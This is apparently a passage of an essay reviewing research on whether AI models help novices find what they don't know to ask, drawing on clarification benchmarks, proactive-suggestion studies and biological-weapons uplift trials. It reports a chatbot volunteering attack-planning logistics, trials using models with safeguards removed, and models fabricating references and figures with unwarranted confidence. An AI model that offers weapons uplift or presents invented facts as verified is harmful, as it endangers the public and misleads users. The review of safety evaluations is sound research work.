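Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that the surrounding software can matter more than the model. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four "harnesses", the programs that give a model its context and manage its use of tools. When information was unclear or missing, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The same model may therefore ask a novice more or fewer questions depending on the product.

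The results were worst when Huang and colleagues left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files. The agents finished these tasks about as often as they did with full instructions (77.5% of the time, against 77.0%). But they kept to the missing rule in only 4.7% of runs, against 98.7% when it was stated, and none of those 4.7% also finished the task. An agent can carry on without noticing that a rule is missing, whereas a missing goal gives it a reason to stop and ask. The homeowner with the white crust had a similar problem, because nothing about her wall looked wet. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because Huang and colleagues chose the rules for each task and general knowledge wouldn't reliably reveal them, while anybody who has read about acetate film has probably read about the fumes.

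Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do this either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing fact. A question like "Can you tell me more about the films?" gives little help to somebody who doesn't know which details matter.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) take a medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain, and reduce it to "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" To reply well, a model has to ask for the patient's age and medical history, how suddenly the pain began, and what the ECG showed. They note that non-experts often write prompts like the reduced version.

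Companies can train models to ask better questions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had improved at asking for relevant context. More than 230 million people a week were using ChatGPT for health questions, and the company listed "figuring out what to ask next" among their reasons. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, physicians judged that the model failed to ask for needed context less often than older models did, and less often than other physicians who had written replies to the same conversations with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI had put special effort into medicine, so a model may not be as good at asking about film storage.

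### Sources to read

Earlier language models often invented references. In one test reviewed in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Invented references seem to be more common where a model has seen little about a subject, and a study in economics found that reliability fell as prompts became more specialized. This weakens the orientation argument, because specialized subjects are also where a search engine helps a beginner least.

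Models that search the web do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, compared with 4.8% for models that ran an ordinary search. Google's agent accounted for the difference, with a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%.

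A dead link does a beginner little harm because he can see that it is dead. A working link to a page that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot, and Rao and colleagues left that problem for separate study. But a person who has learned the term "vinegar syndrome" can find good sources with a search engine, so he needs a model less for this operation than for the other four.

### Points nobody asked about

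The argument depends most on whether models volunteer things, because the man won't search for a danger he doesn't suspect.

The best-known account of a chatbot answering questions its user hadn't thought to ask comes from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Gabriel Dance reported it in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article that The Star reprinted. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot went beyond the laboratory work to how an attacker might plan the rest of an attack, and Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He said the chatbot's maker later added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient.

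Relman wouldn't name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement, and he asked the newspaper to withhold the details. Outsiders therefore can't judge how good the unrequested material was. He is also an expert who has advised the federal government on biological threats, so his account is weaker evidence about novices. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who commented on other transcripts the Times collected, thought the ones with logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

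*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models volunteer useful points in everyday conversations, using 198 simulated dialogues on harmless subjects. At 624 places, the user had implied a need without stating it, and a language model had written down in advance what a good reply would pick up on. In one dialogue, a user who has finished preparing an event mentions that he will load his hatchback after work. One reply wishes him a safe drive, while a better one tells him to pack in reverse order so that the things he needs first come out first.

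In the first few turns, when the user had revealed a single relevant detail, Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, did best, identifying the implied need 72.9% of the time. Its score fell to 17.0% once the user had indicated that the task was finished. GPT-5.5 had the best score at that stage, 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models tested scored below 20%.

Harfi and colleagues suspect that the differences between models at this late stage come from how the models tend to behave as well as from what they can do. Scores on standard ability tests predicted these differences poorly. When the researchers showed a model the criteria for a good late reply, human raters preferred its new reply to its usual one in 80% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

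Models are most likely to volunteer something at the beginning of a conversation, which helps a novice because that is when he usually describes his goal. If he announces later that he has boxed up all the films together and is done, he is more likely to get congratulations than a warning. However, most of the needs in these dialogues take common sense to spot, not specialist knowledge, and a language model judged the replies, so the scores may not carry over to a technical field.

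*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that most systems built to take the initiative deal only with uncertainty that somebody has already recognized, such as a missing date. It reserves "unknown unknowns" for gaps that neither the user nor the system has yet put into a question. By that standard, the man's problem is fairly easy. Archivists have written about the fumes for decades, so a model only has to raise a point that is probably already in its training text. *PROPER Agents* (2026) describes a system that deliberately looks for such points by listing what a user may have left out before replying. It helped most where unstated risks or trade-offs mattered.

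### Letting the models ask

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) took this idea further with a system called Co-STORM. The user names a topic and watches several language-model agents discuss it. Some play experts with different backgrounds, who ask each other questions and answer them from web searches. Another plays a moderator who knows enough to ask good questions. The user can interrupt at any time to steer the discussion. The system keeps a mind map of what has come up and, at the end, writes a report with citations.

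The moderator's job is to stop the experts from going over the same ground. It looks at passages that the searches have returned but nobody has used, and gives each passage a score:

score = √(similarity to the topic × (1 − similarity to the question that retrieved it))

A passage scores well if it is about the topic but doesn't answer the question that led to it. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 to both the topic and the question scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.40. A passage with a similarity of 0.6 to the topic but only 0.2 to the question scores √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69, so the moderator would favor it when writing its next question. If the experts had searched for ways to scan old film, a passage about fumes spreading between reels would likely score well.

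In tests with simulated users, removing the moderator lowered the quality of the reports more than cutting the experts down to one. The moderator works from web pages that ordinary searches have already found, which partly supports the skeptics. But those searches were about something else, and a person skimming the results for an answer to his own question would probably have passed over the information the moderator used.

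Jiang and colleagues then recruited 20 volunteers. Half compared Co-STORM with Google Search, and half compared it with a chatbot that searched the web and answered one question at a time. (The researchers dropped one person from the second group because of a missing usage record.) Each volunteer researched one topic with each system and rated both from 1 to 5. Co-STORM's largest lead over Google was in serendipity, meaning how much the system turned up that the volunteer hadn't been looking for. Co-STORM averaged 3.90 and Google 2.70. In the second group, Co-STORM averaged 3.78 for serendipity and the chatbot 2.78. In the first group, 70% preferred Co-STORM to Google, and in the second, 78% preferred it to the chatbot.

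With so few volunteers, the exact figures don't mean much. They also rated their own experience, and nobody tested what they had learned or whether they could use it. Four of the 19 said the chatbot was better at following instructions when they had a clear target, which fits the idea that Co-STORM is for people who don't yet know what they want.

Jiang and colleagues built the chatbot on a 2024 model, and it answered only what the user asked. Its rating for serendipity was almost the same as Google's, though different people rated the two. If the ratings are roughly right, conversing with a model did little by itself to show people what they were missing. Co-STORM did better because its agents asked questions that the users hadn't.

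A person can get some of the same effect from an ordinary chatbot by typing "What should I be asking about these films?", which requires no technical vocabulary. A search engine can answer this question only if somebody has written a page of general advice, which is likely for home movies and less likely for a narrow research method. The person still has to suspect that he is missing something, so someone who thinks his only problem is the projector would not think to ask.

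## Desk trials comparing novices with models and novices with the internet

Testing models by themselves doesn't show whether novices get more from a model than they could from the web. Since 2023, several teams have studied this in uplift trials with desk tasks, which people do on paper or on a computer, such as answering biology questions or writing a plan. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, pointed out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear how much that would help a novice.

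### What the control group may use

The MIT classroom exercise had no internet-only control group. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) justifies including one by noting that earlier tests had shown that people could get dangerous information out of models, but not that models made it easier to get than existing resources did.

The company told its controls that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines. A proctor also watched the experts' screens. A control who reads AI-written summaries gets part of the treatment, which makes the measured uplift too small.

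A strict control group shows how much models add to a web without them, which is what the orientation argument is about. But it doesn't show how much a new model adds for someone who already sees AI answers in search results, which a company deciding whether to release that model would also want to know. Strict control groups are also becoming harder to keep free of AI, because participants can still open web pages that models wrote.

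Some trials also exclude non-AI sources. RAND, a US research organization, barred all the teams in its trial from using print materials, such as library textbooks. Beginners outside a trial can also ask a teacher or post on a forum. A trial that compares models with web searches may therefore exaggerate how much models add to the sources beginners already have.

### Two trials with 2023 models

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had the internet and a model. The 12 teams worked for seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person.

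Four experts scored the plans for biological feasibility and four others scored them for operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, because a plan that is hopeless in one respect won't work.

Teams with models averaged 3.30 and teams without them 3.52. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

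With 12 teams, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation from the published team scores gives a range for the effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the web. A member of one team said the model "just saves time" and seemed to have only information that was already in the literature.

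The 12 teams weren't novices either, since each was supposed to include someone with relevant biology experience. Mouton and colleagues added three less balanced teams to one scenario and gave them all models. Two of these teams knew very little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. So having a model did not bring these beginners up to the level of the other teams. But no beginners worked with the internet alone, and they might have done even worse.

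The third extra team knew language models well but had no background in biology or in planning operations. It got the highest score, 5.24. After reading its chat logs, the researchers attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers. This is good evidence for the skeptics, because people from outside the field found the relevant literature and understood it. The score is less reliable than the others, though. Only four experts judged the plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the team would have come second. Its members were also researchers by profession, who presumably knew how to read a paper outside their own subject.

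OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, spending roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after the company corrected for multiple comparisons. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

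The biologists gained more than the students, but they also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent a fair amount of time struggling with its safeguards. The trial can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the refusals, so it doesn't establish that people need to know a subject to benefit from a model.

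After looking at what participants had searched for, the company concluded that methods and troubleshooting tips were "just a quick internet search away". This is weak evidence against the orientation argument, because the tasks were "discrete and specific requests". The published example names a technical goal and asks for the method, equipment and materials, so anyone given it already has the terms to search for. That is close to the librarians' known-item search, and a poor test of what someone with only a vague goal would find.

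One of the five tasks, ideation, involved choosing what to attempt. It was the only task on which more than a few people scored 9 or 10 for accuracy, so people with some university biology may find the broadest kind of orientation fairly easy to get.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials were too limited to be treated as conclusive. The two trials are also out of date, as is the skeptical conclusion that Peppin and colleagues drew from trials of this period.

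### Writing plans with better models

In trials Anthropic reported in September 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list the scores as 2.53 times the control group's for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

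Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's result and noted how much models had improved in between. Removing the safeguards probably mattered too. Few people took part, and Zhang and colleagues complain that some earlier uplift trials had only 8 to 10 participants.

Writing a whole plan tests orientation better than answering five specific questions, because the writer has to decide which problems the plan should cover. A plan can fail because the writer never thought of a problem or because they solved it badly. Only overlooked problems are evidence about unknown unknowns, and Anthropic's post doesn't separate the two kinds of failure in its count of critical failures.

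In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a result for a narrower task, writing a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions). The odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with models as for non-experts with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have.

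When the institute grades protocols written by models alone, a score below five out of ten means that something essential is missing. If it graded the non-experts' protocols the same way, the models helped people avoid omissions, which is part of orientation. But the participants already knew which procedure to write about.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, with or without a model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used one. For biology, participants had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Plans written with a model sometimes earned expert-level ratings as instructions, but the researchers confirmed "material" uplift only in the radiological domain. They counted a gain as material only if it was both statistically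 significant and large enough to matter, so the model may still have helped in biology.

One group in this trial wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with one on the second. Whatever the model added was something people hadn't found after a day of searching, so this comes fairly close to measuring unknown unknowns. But most plans would improve with a second day's work, and because no group revised a plan without a model, the comparison mixes that improvement with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues also told participants which agent and target to plan for, so the participants didn't have to work out where to start.

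### Fifty-seven novices and eight benchmarks

The most detailed trial with novices is by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They used eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The ten participants without a science or engineering background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Because each person worked under both conditions, differences in ability largely cancel out. The other 47, who could program, did long coding and design tasks, and each usually did one task and stayed in one group.

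Participants had much more time than in OpenAI's trial, from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for roughly the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", which is a slight exaggeration because 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, while accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

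The overall figure hides large differences between tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | 0.051 | 0.277 | +0.226 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (practical questions) | 0.104 | 0.413 | +0.309 |
| One of three coding tasks in ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | +0.611 |
| Long-Form Virology (design task, key paper supplied) | 0.582 | 0.534 | −0.048 |

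On the first two of these tests, novices with models also beat experts without models, who scored 0.222 and 0.310. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 0.325 and the novices with models 0.253.

The controls did very badly, and their 5.1% on the virology test may not be much better than chance, depending on how long the questions were. Many of the questions list between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for identifying every true one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time.

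All participants submitted a best guess every 30 minutes. On most benchmarks, the scores of people with models rose over time, while the controls' scores stayed largely flat. If berrypicking had worked, the controls would have picked up better search terms from what they read and given better answers later. This is probably the best evidence from any of these trials that a beginner can't get into a specialized subject just by searching. But most of the people answering written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well, and could submit and finish once they stopped making progress. A person with a strong motive might persist for much longer.

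Novices with models sometimes scored far below models working alone. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. A participant who pasted in each question and copied the reply should have come close to the models' scores, so the novices probably distrusted good answers as well as prompting poorly. Novices with models beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 0.278 to 0.211, but this result is less convincing because a few participants had found the full text of some questions online.

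### The task that came with the paper

The advantage disappeared on Long-Form Virology, a design task in six parts. The researchers gave all participants the published paper describing the underlying method and two hours to study it. Novices with only the internet scored 0.582 and novices with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it.

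The orientation argument predicts this result. If models help beginners mostly by leading them to the right source, people who already have that source should gain little. When the models did the task alone, with web access but without the paper, they consistently found the appropriate literature.

Zhang and colleagues give two caveats. First, they mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. On one part, three of the ten criteria for grading the models covered that section, so they graded people's work on the other seven. Second, two of the four models they tested on their own refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero.

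Both problems mainly affect the comparison between people and models. The two groups of novices had the same incomplete instructions, so the omission can't easily explain why they scored alike. Refusals might explain it if they kept novices from getting help the models could have given. Across the whole study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, but this task may have triggered refusals more often than most tasks did.

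A bigger problem is that nobody tried the same task without the paper. About 15 people took part, seven or eight in each group, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. The task also took longer than any other. The participants' backgrounds probably don't explain the result, since people from the same technically trained pool gained a lot from models on two of the three coding tasks in ABC-Bench. But models are especially good at coding, so the comparison is rough.

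A paper also gives a novice more than orientation. If the man with the sour-smelling home movies is given a good storage guide, he learns the term "vinegar syndrome", but he also learns about the fumes and what to do about them, so he needs a model less for all of these things. The result would look the same if models helped novices only by giving them answers that were also in the paper.

### Questions that somebody else wrote

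Most of the other benchmarks can't show whether models orient people, because they give the novice a finished question. A troubleshooting question, for example, describes in technical language an experiment that has gone wrong and asks which statements about it are true. Its author knew which details mattered and included them. Similarly, if someone told the man with the films to ask a chatbot, "How should I store acetate reels that have vinegar syndrome?", he could do so without understanding the question. A good reply would show that the model can answer it, but not that the model would have brought up vinegar syndrome if he hadn't.

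The controls got about 5% right on the same questions, which included the technical terms, so a lack of terms can't explain their low score. Skeptics who say that anyone can look things up also have to explain it. The controls may not have understood what they found, or may not have known which pages to believe, as Anthropic's account of a cluttered internet would suggest. In that case, models were helping people at a later stage than in the orientation argument, and a list of search terms would not have helped novices much.

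Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence in the participants' comments and answers, which they labelled using language models and compared between the two groups. Access to models increased the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by an estimated 37.2 percentage points, and the share that listed resources by 16.1 points. It did not significantly change how often people did independent research or explained things for themselves. Zhang and colleagues infer that correcting errors may explain the higher scores better than gathering information does.

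This finding is tentative. The interval around the 37.2 points runs from 5.6 to 66.5, and only 16.9% of the participants with models corrected a major error, according to the same labels. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the statistical model weights different questions. Correcting errors and scoring well were also both associated with having a model, which doesn't show that one caused the other. When asked which kind of help was most useful, more participants chose explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) than spotting errors (12%).

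Correcting errors also overlaps with orientation. The homeowner who has decided that the white crust on her wall is mold won't ask whether she is wrong. If a model's answer corrects her, it has dealt with an unknown unknown, even though she didn't think she was missing a search term. The novices in this study needed this help because they judged their own answers poorly. Those who said they were 100% confident scored about 0.45 with models and about 0.35 without them.

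Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people computer-security challenges whose questions led them step by step through an attack. Only half had access to models. On the easiest challenge, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, though most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

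The novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. One would expect this pattern if models orient people, but early questions are also often easier, and a beginner who gets stuck halfway can't show any gain on the later ones. The researchers had also written the questions in advance, as in the biology benchmarks.

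### A trial that would isolate orientation

Researchers could separate orientation from the other things a model does by randomly assigning novices to four groups. Every novice would get a goal in plain words. The first group would have only the internet, the second would also get a reading list, the third would also get a model, and the fourth would also get both.

The reading list would name the subproblems, the technical terms and the best sources, but contain no answers. For the home movies, it might include "acetate decay", "film shrinkage", "storing damaged reels separately" and "scanning shrunken film", and name a storage guide. The design differs from Long-Form Virology, in which participants received the source itself.

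Suppose graders then score each person's plan for saving the films from 0 to 100. The quantity of interest is the interaction, meaning how much the model's effect changes when people already have the list:

interaction = (score with both − score with list only) − (score with model only − score with neither)

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show three ways the trial could turn out.

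| Possible finding | Neither | List only | Model only | Both | Model's effect without the list | Model's effect with the list | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models orient novices | 30 | 55 | 60 | 65 | +30 | +10 | −20 |
| Models help in other ways | 30 | 55 | 50 | 75 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Novices need orientation before a model helps | 30 | 55 | 35 | 80 | +5 | +25 | +20 |

If models orient novices, the model would add 30 points for people without the list but only 10 for people who have it. The 20-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much of the model's benefit was orientation, because the list had already given that help. The other 10 points would come from help such as explaining, answering questions and correcting mistakes.

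An interaction of zero would mean that models help people who already know what to look for as much as they help people who don't. The argument from orientation would then be wrong about why models help. A positive interaction would count more strongly against the argument, because it would mean that a model is of little use to a novice until someone tells him what to ask, as critics suspected in 2023.

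If the list alone raised scores by only two or three points, not knowing what to ask would not be much of an obstacle on this task, regardless of how much the model raised scores.

No published desk trial in biology has all four groups working on the same task. One could try to assemble them from Zhang and colleagues by treating the coding task in the table above as the version without a list and Long-Form Virology as the version with one. The interaction would be −0.048 − 0.611, or about −0.66. The two tasks differ in so many ways that this figure is meaningless, even though it looks like overwhelming support for the orientation argument.

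If people with the list already score close to the maximum, a model can't raise their scores much, and the interaction comes out negative even if the model orients nobody. The task therefore has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The choice of scale can also create an interaction. Rises in the success rate from 5% to 15% and from 45% to 55% are both ten percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 3.4 and the second by about 1.5. Researchers would have to decide before the trial whether to compare percentage points or odds.

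It would also need many participants. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 participants, 25 in each group, the standard error of the interaction would be 8 points, so an estimate of −20 would have a 95% interval from about −36 to −4. Comparing 50 people with models and 50 without would give a standard error of only 4 points. Measuring the interaction that precisely would take 400 participants, four times as many as OpenAI recruited.

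Researchers could learn more from each participant by recording when each subproblem on the list first came up, and whether it came from the novice, a web page or the model. If a chat log showed that a novice asked only about projector bulbs and the model then mentioned the fumes, researchers wouldn't have to infer from test scores that the model had told him something he wouldn't have asked about. With a harmless subject, they could also publish the tasks, grading criteria and logs, which OpenAI largely withheld for safety reasons. The subject would need to have few web pages for beginners, because otherwise the controls would find much of the reading list by themselves.

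## Whether the model's overview is accurate and deep enough

Premise 4 is that the novice can use what the model supplies. One objection is that the model's overview will be shallow, or wrong in ways a novice can't see.

An overview can leave out something that matters (omission), contain something false (error), or make the reader feel he knows enough when he doesn't (false assurance). Suppose the man with the sour-smelling home movies asks a model what to do. The reply might explain vinegar syndrome and recommend scanning the film, but omit that the fumes can spread to healthy reels. It might wrongly say that a few weeks of fresh air will restore the film. Even a correct list of five steps can give false assurance if it looks so complete that he books the scan and reads nothing else.

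Omissions weaken the argument from orientation the most. The man could catch an error by looking the claim up, but if the overview leaves out the fumes, he has no claim to look up and still doesn't know to ask about them. False assurance makes both errors and omissions harder to fix, because he sees no reason to keep looking.

### Advice the user can't judge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, described a paradox in The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad, while an expert who could tell has less need of the help.

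The same doubt came up when more than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview for biological risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that several experts independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One expert cautioned that this impression might come partly from the difficulty of recognizing errors outside one's own field.

The paradox, like Meno's argument that nobody can inquire into anything, is too strong if it treats knowledge as all or nothing. People who can't repair a car still notice when it won't start after the mechanic returns it. They also get second opinions from doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

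The paradox also applies to web pages. The homeowner with the white crust on her cellar wall can judge a dozen web pages about sealants no better than a dozen chatbot replies. Uplift compares novices who use models with novices who use only the web, so bad advice from models reduces it only to the extent that models mislead novices more than the web does. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored much higher than those with the internet alone, so the models must have helped more than they misled.

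Still, a web page usually has an author, a date and perhaps comments from people who tried the advice, but a model's reply may offer no such clues. Chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, found that it gave calculated figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. They could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures independently.

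### Three ways to check

A novice can check a model's answer by asking another model. Suppose two models each get 20% of his questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Even if they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, an answer they agree on will be wrong only about 6% of the time (4 in 68).

But models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If both give the same wrong answer to 15% of the questions and the right answer to 75%, an answer they agree on will be wrong about 17% of the time. The novice would feel much surer of that answer, but it would be hardly more reliable than one model's. Two models may also leave out the same thing, and comparing their replies would not reveal it.

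He can also ask one model the same question in separate conversations. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in different sessions. Even without training, he could see that the estimates differed and that at least one was wrong, though he wouldn't know which.

Asking a model to check its work helps somewhat. Anthropic described an employee who had a Claude model write a tutorial on adapting programming techniques from one kind of computer chip to another. Over 38 turns, the user caught four factual errors. The model could find the right answer when the user questioned a claim, but it hadn't verified its claims before writing them. A request to "triple-check" uncovered four more mistakes, including a function that the model had invented. A beginner could have made that request. But the user asked for fact-checking twice and still found errors, and a beginner might have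 stopped once the model reported that it had checked.

Opening the sources is a good way to catch invented references and misreported results. It is less effective for catching omissions, because a person checking one sentence in a paper may read only that sentence. If he reads the pages around it, he may find what the model left out, but then he is doing the searching that the overview was meant to replace. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how often novices did independent research when they had models.

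Trying the advice can expose a mistake that nobody would have noticed on paper, but the result may come late. The crust returns months after the homeowner has scrubbed it off, and healthy reels that the man has stored beside the sour ones may show no decay for years. The cause may also be unclear. If the film tears in the projector, he can't easily tell whether the advice was wrong or he threaded the film badly. The same problem arises with wrong advice in a laboratory.

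So Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's paradox is not strictly true, because a novice who can't judge advice beforehand can still discover that some of it is bad. He can discover errors much more easily than omissions.

### Biologists on unfamiliar ground

Trained people can also accept a model's mistakes. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a 299-page report on a hypothetical biological risk that he and 42 other scientists were about to publish. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) All of them had at first been skeptical of the report's conclusion, and their analysis had not been available to the models or the public.

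Esvelt gave 12 people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict what the report would describe. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two could use only the web. A language model then graded their answers from 0 to 100, using criteria drawn from the report. The group with Claude averaged 28.5, and the web-only group averaged 43.5. The most relevant existing article, a magazine piece from 2010, scored 36 on the same criteria.

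The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only two people in the control group. Skeptics may find it more interesting that the highest-scoring participant used the magazine article and Wikipedia.

The participants with Sonnet most often went wrong by accepting an early assertion that seemed to rule out the outcome in the report. They then overlooked several considerations that would have counted against that assertion. An error near the start of an overview can therefore cause omissions later, because people don't explore a possibility they think they have eliminated.

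Esvelt himself then questioned Sonnet for 15 minutes, trying not to give it any of the information that would earn marks. He asked it to give examples, extrapolate and reconsider, whether or not it had been right. The resulting summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 5 after similar questioning and repeated its mistaken claim even when he asked it to reconsider.

Esvelt acknowledged that he may have unintentionally given hints and that he knew which tangents to avoid. Even so, Sonnet could apparently reason to a good answer that ten biologists had not gotten from it.

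The study is weak evidence about whether models can orient people to public knowledge, since the answer wasn't public and had surprised the experts who worked it out. A model from 2024 should do better with a well-documented point such as the fumes from old film. The participants largely took the model's first claims at face value, even though they had more training than any novice, and that behavior is probably common beyond this study.

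### What people learn from a summary

*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* provides a rough measure of what models leave out. Two raters compared models' answers to background questions with the answers in published reviews of medical evidence. The average score was 2.86 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (a good match), with a standard deviation of 1.19. The published answers were more relevant and nuanced than the models' answers, which gave more general background.

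This is a poor result for somebody writing a medical review, but a beginner who wants to know what a subject involves may need general background more than nuance. The raters also thought the models and the reviews both covered important points. If other subjects are similar, a model's overview is more likely to lack depth than breadth.

Other researchers have studied how summaries affect the people who read them. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In one, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice about planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice. They could search or ask questions for as long as they liked (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google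 search*).

Across the experiments, people who learned from models' summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. The advice they wrote was shorter and varied less from person to person, and readers were less likely to adopt it.

Melumad and Yun checked whether the two groups had simply seen different facts. In an experiment with 1,979 people, everyone typed one query and received the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another, everyone used Google, but one group saw an AI Overview and the other saw ordinary results. The summaries still led to shallower learning. Participants reported shallower knowledge even when the summaries included live links to web pages.

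This is good evidence of false assurance. People with ChatGPT could have kept asking questions, and people with links could have opened them, but they felt ready to give advice sooner. It is weaker evidence of omission, because the experiments didn't test whether anyone had missed an essential part of the subject. Depth was also partly self-reported. Original advice may be welcome in gardening, but ten beginners who ask the same technical question should mostly get the same answer.

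The similarity is a problem if the answer has a gap, because ten people who read nearly the same summary may all miss a point that any of them might have found by reading different web pages.

Hedrih (2026) pointed out in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that participants earned the same amount however good their advice was. A person who cared about the outcome might read more.

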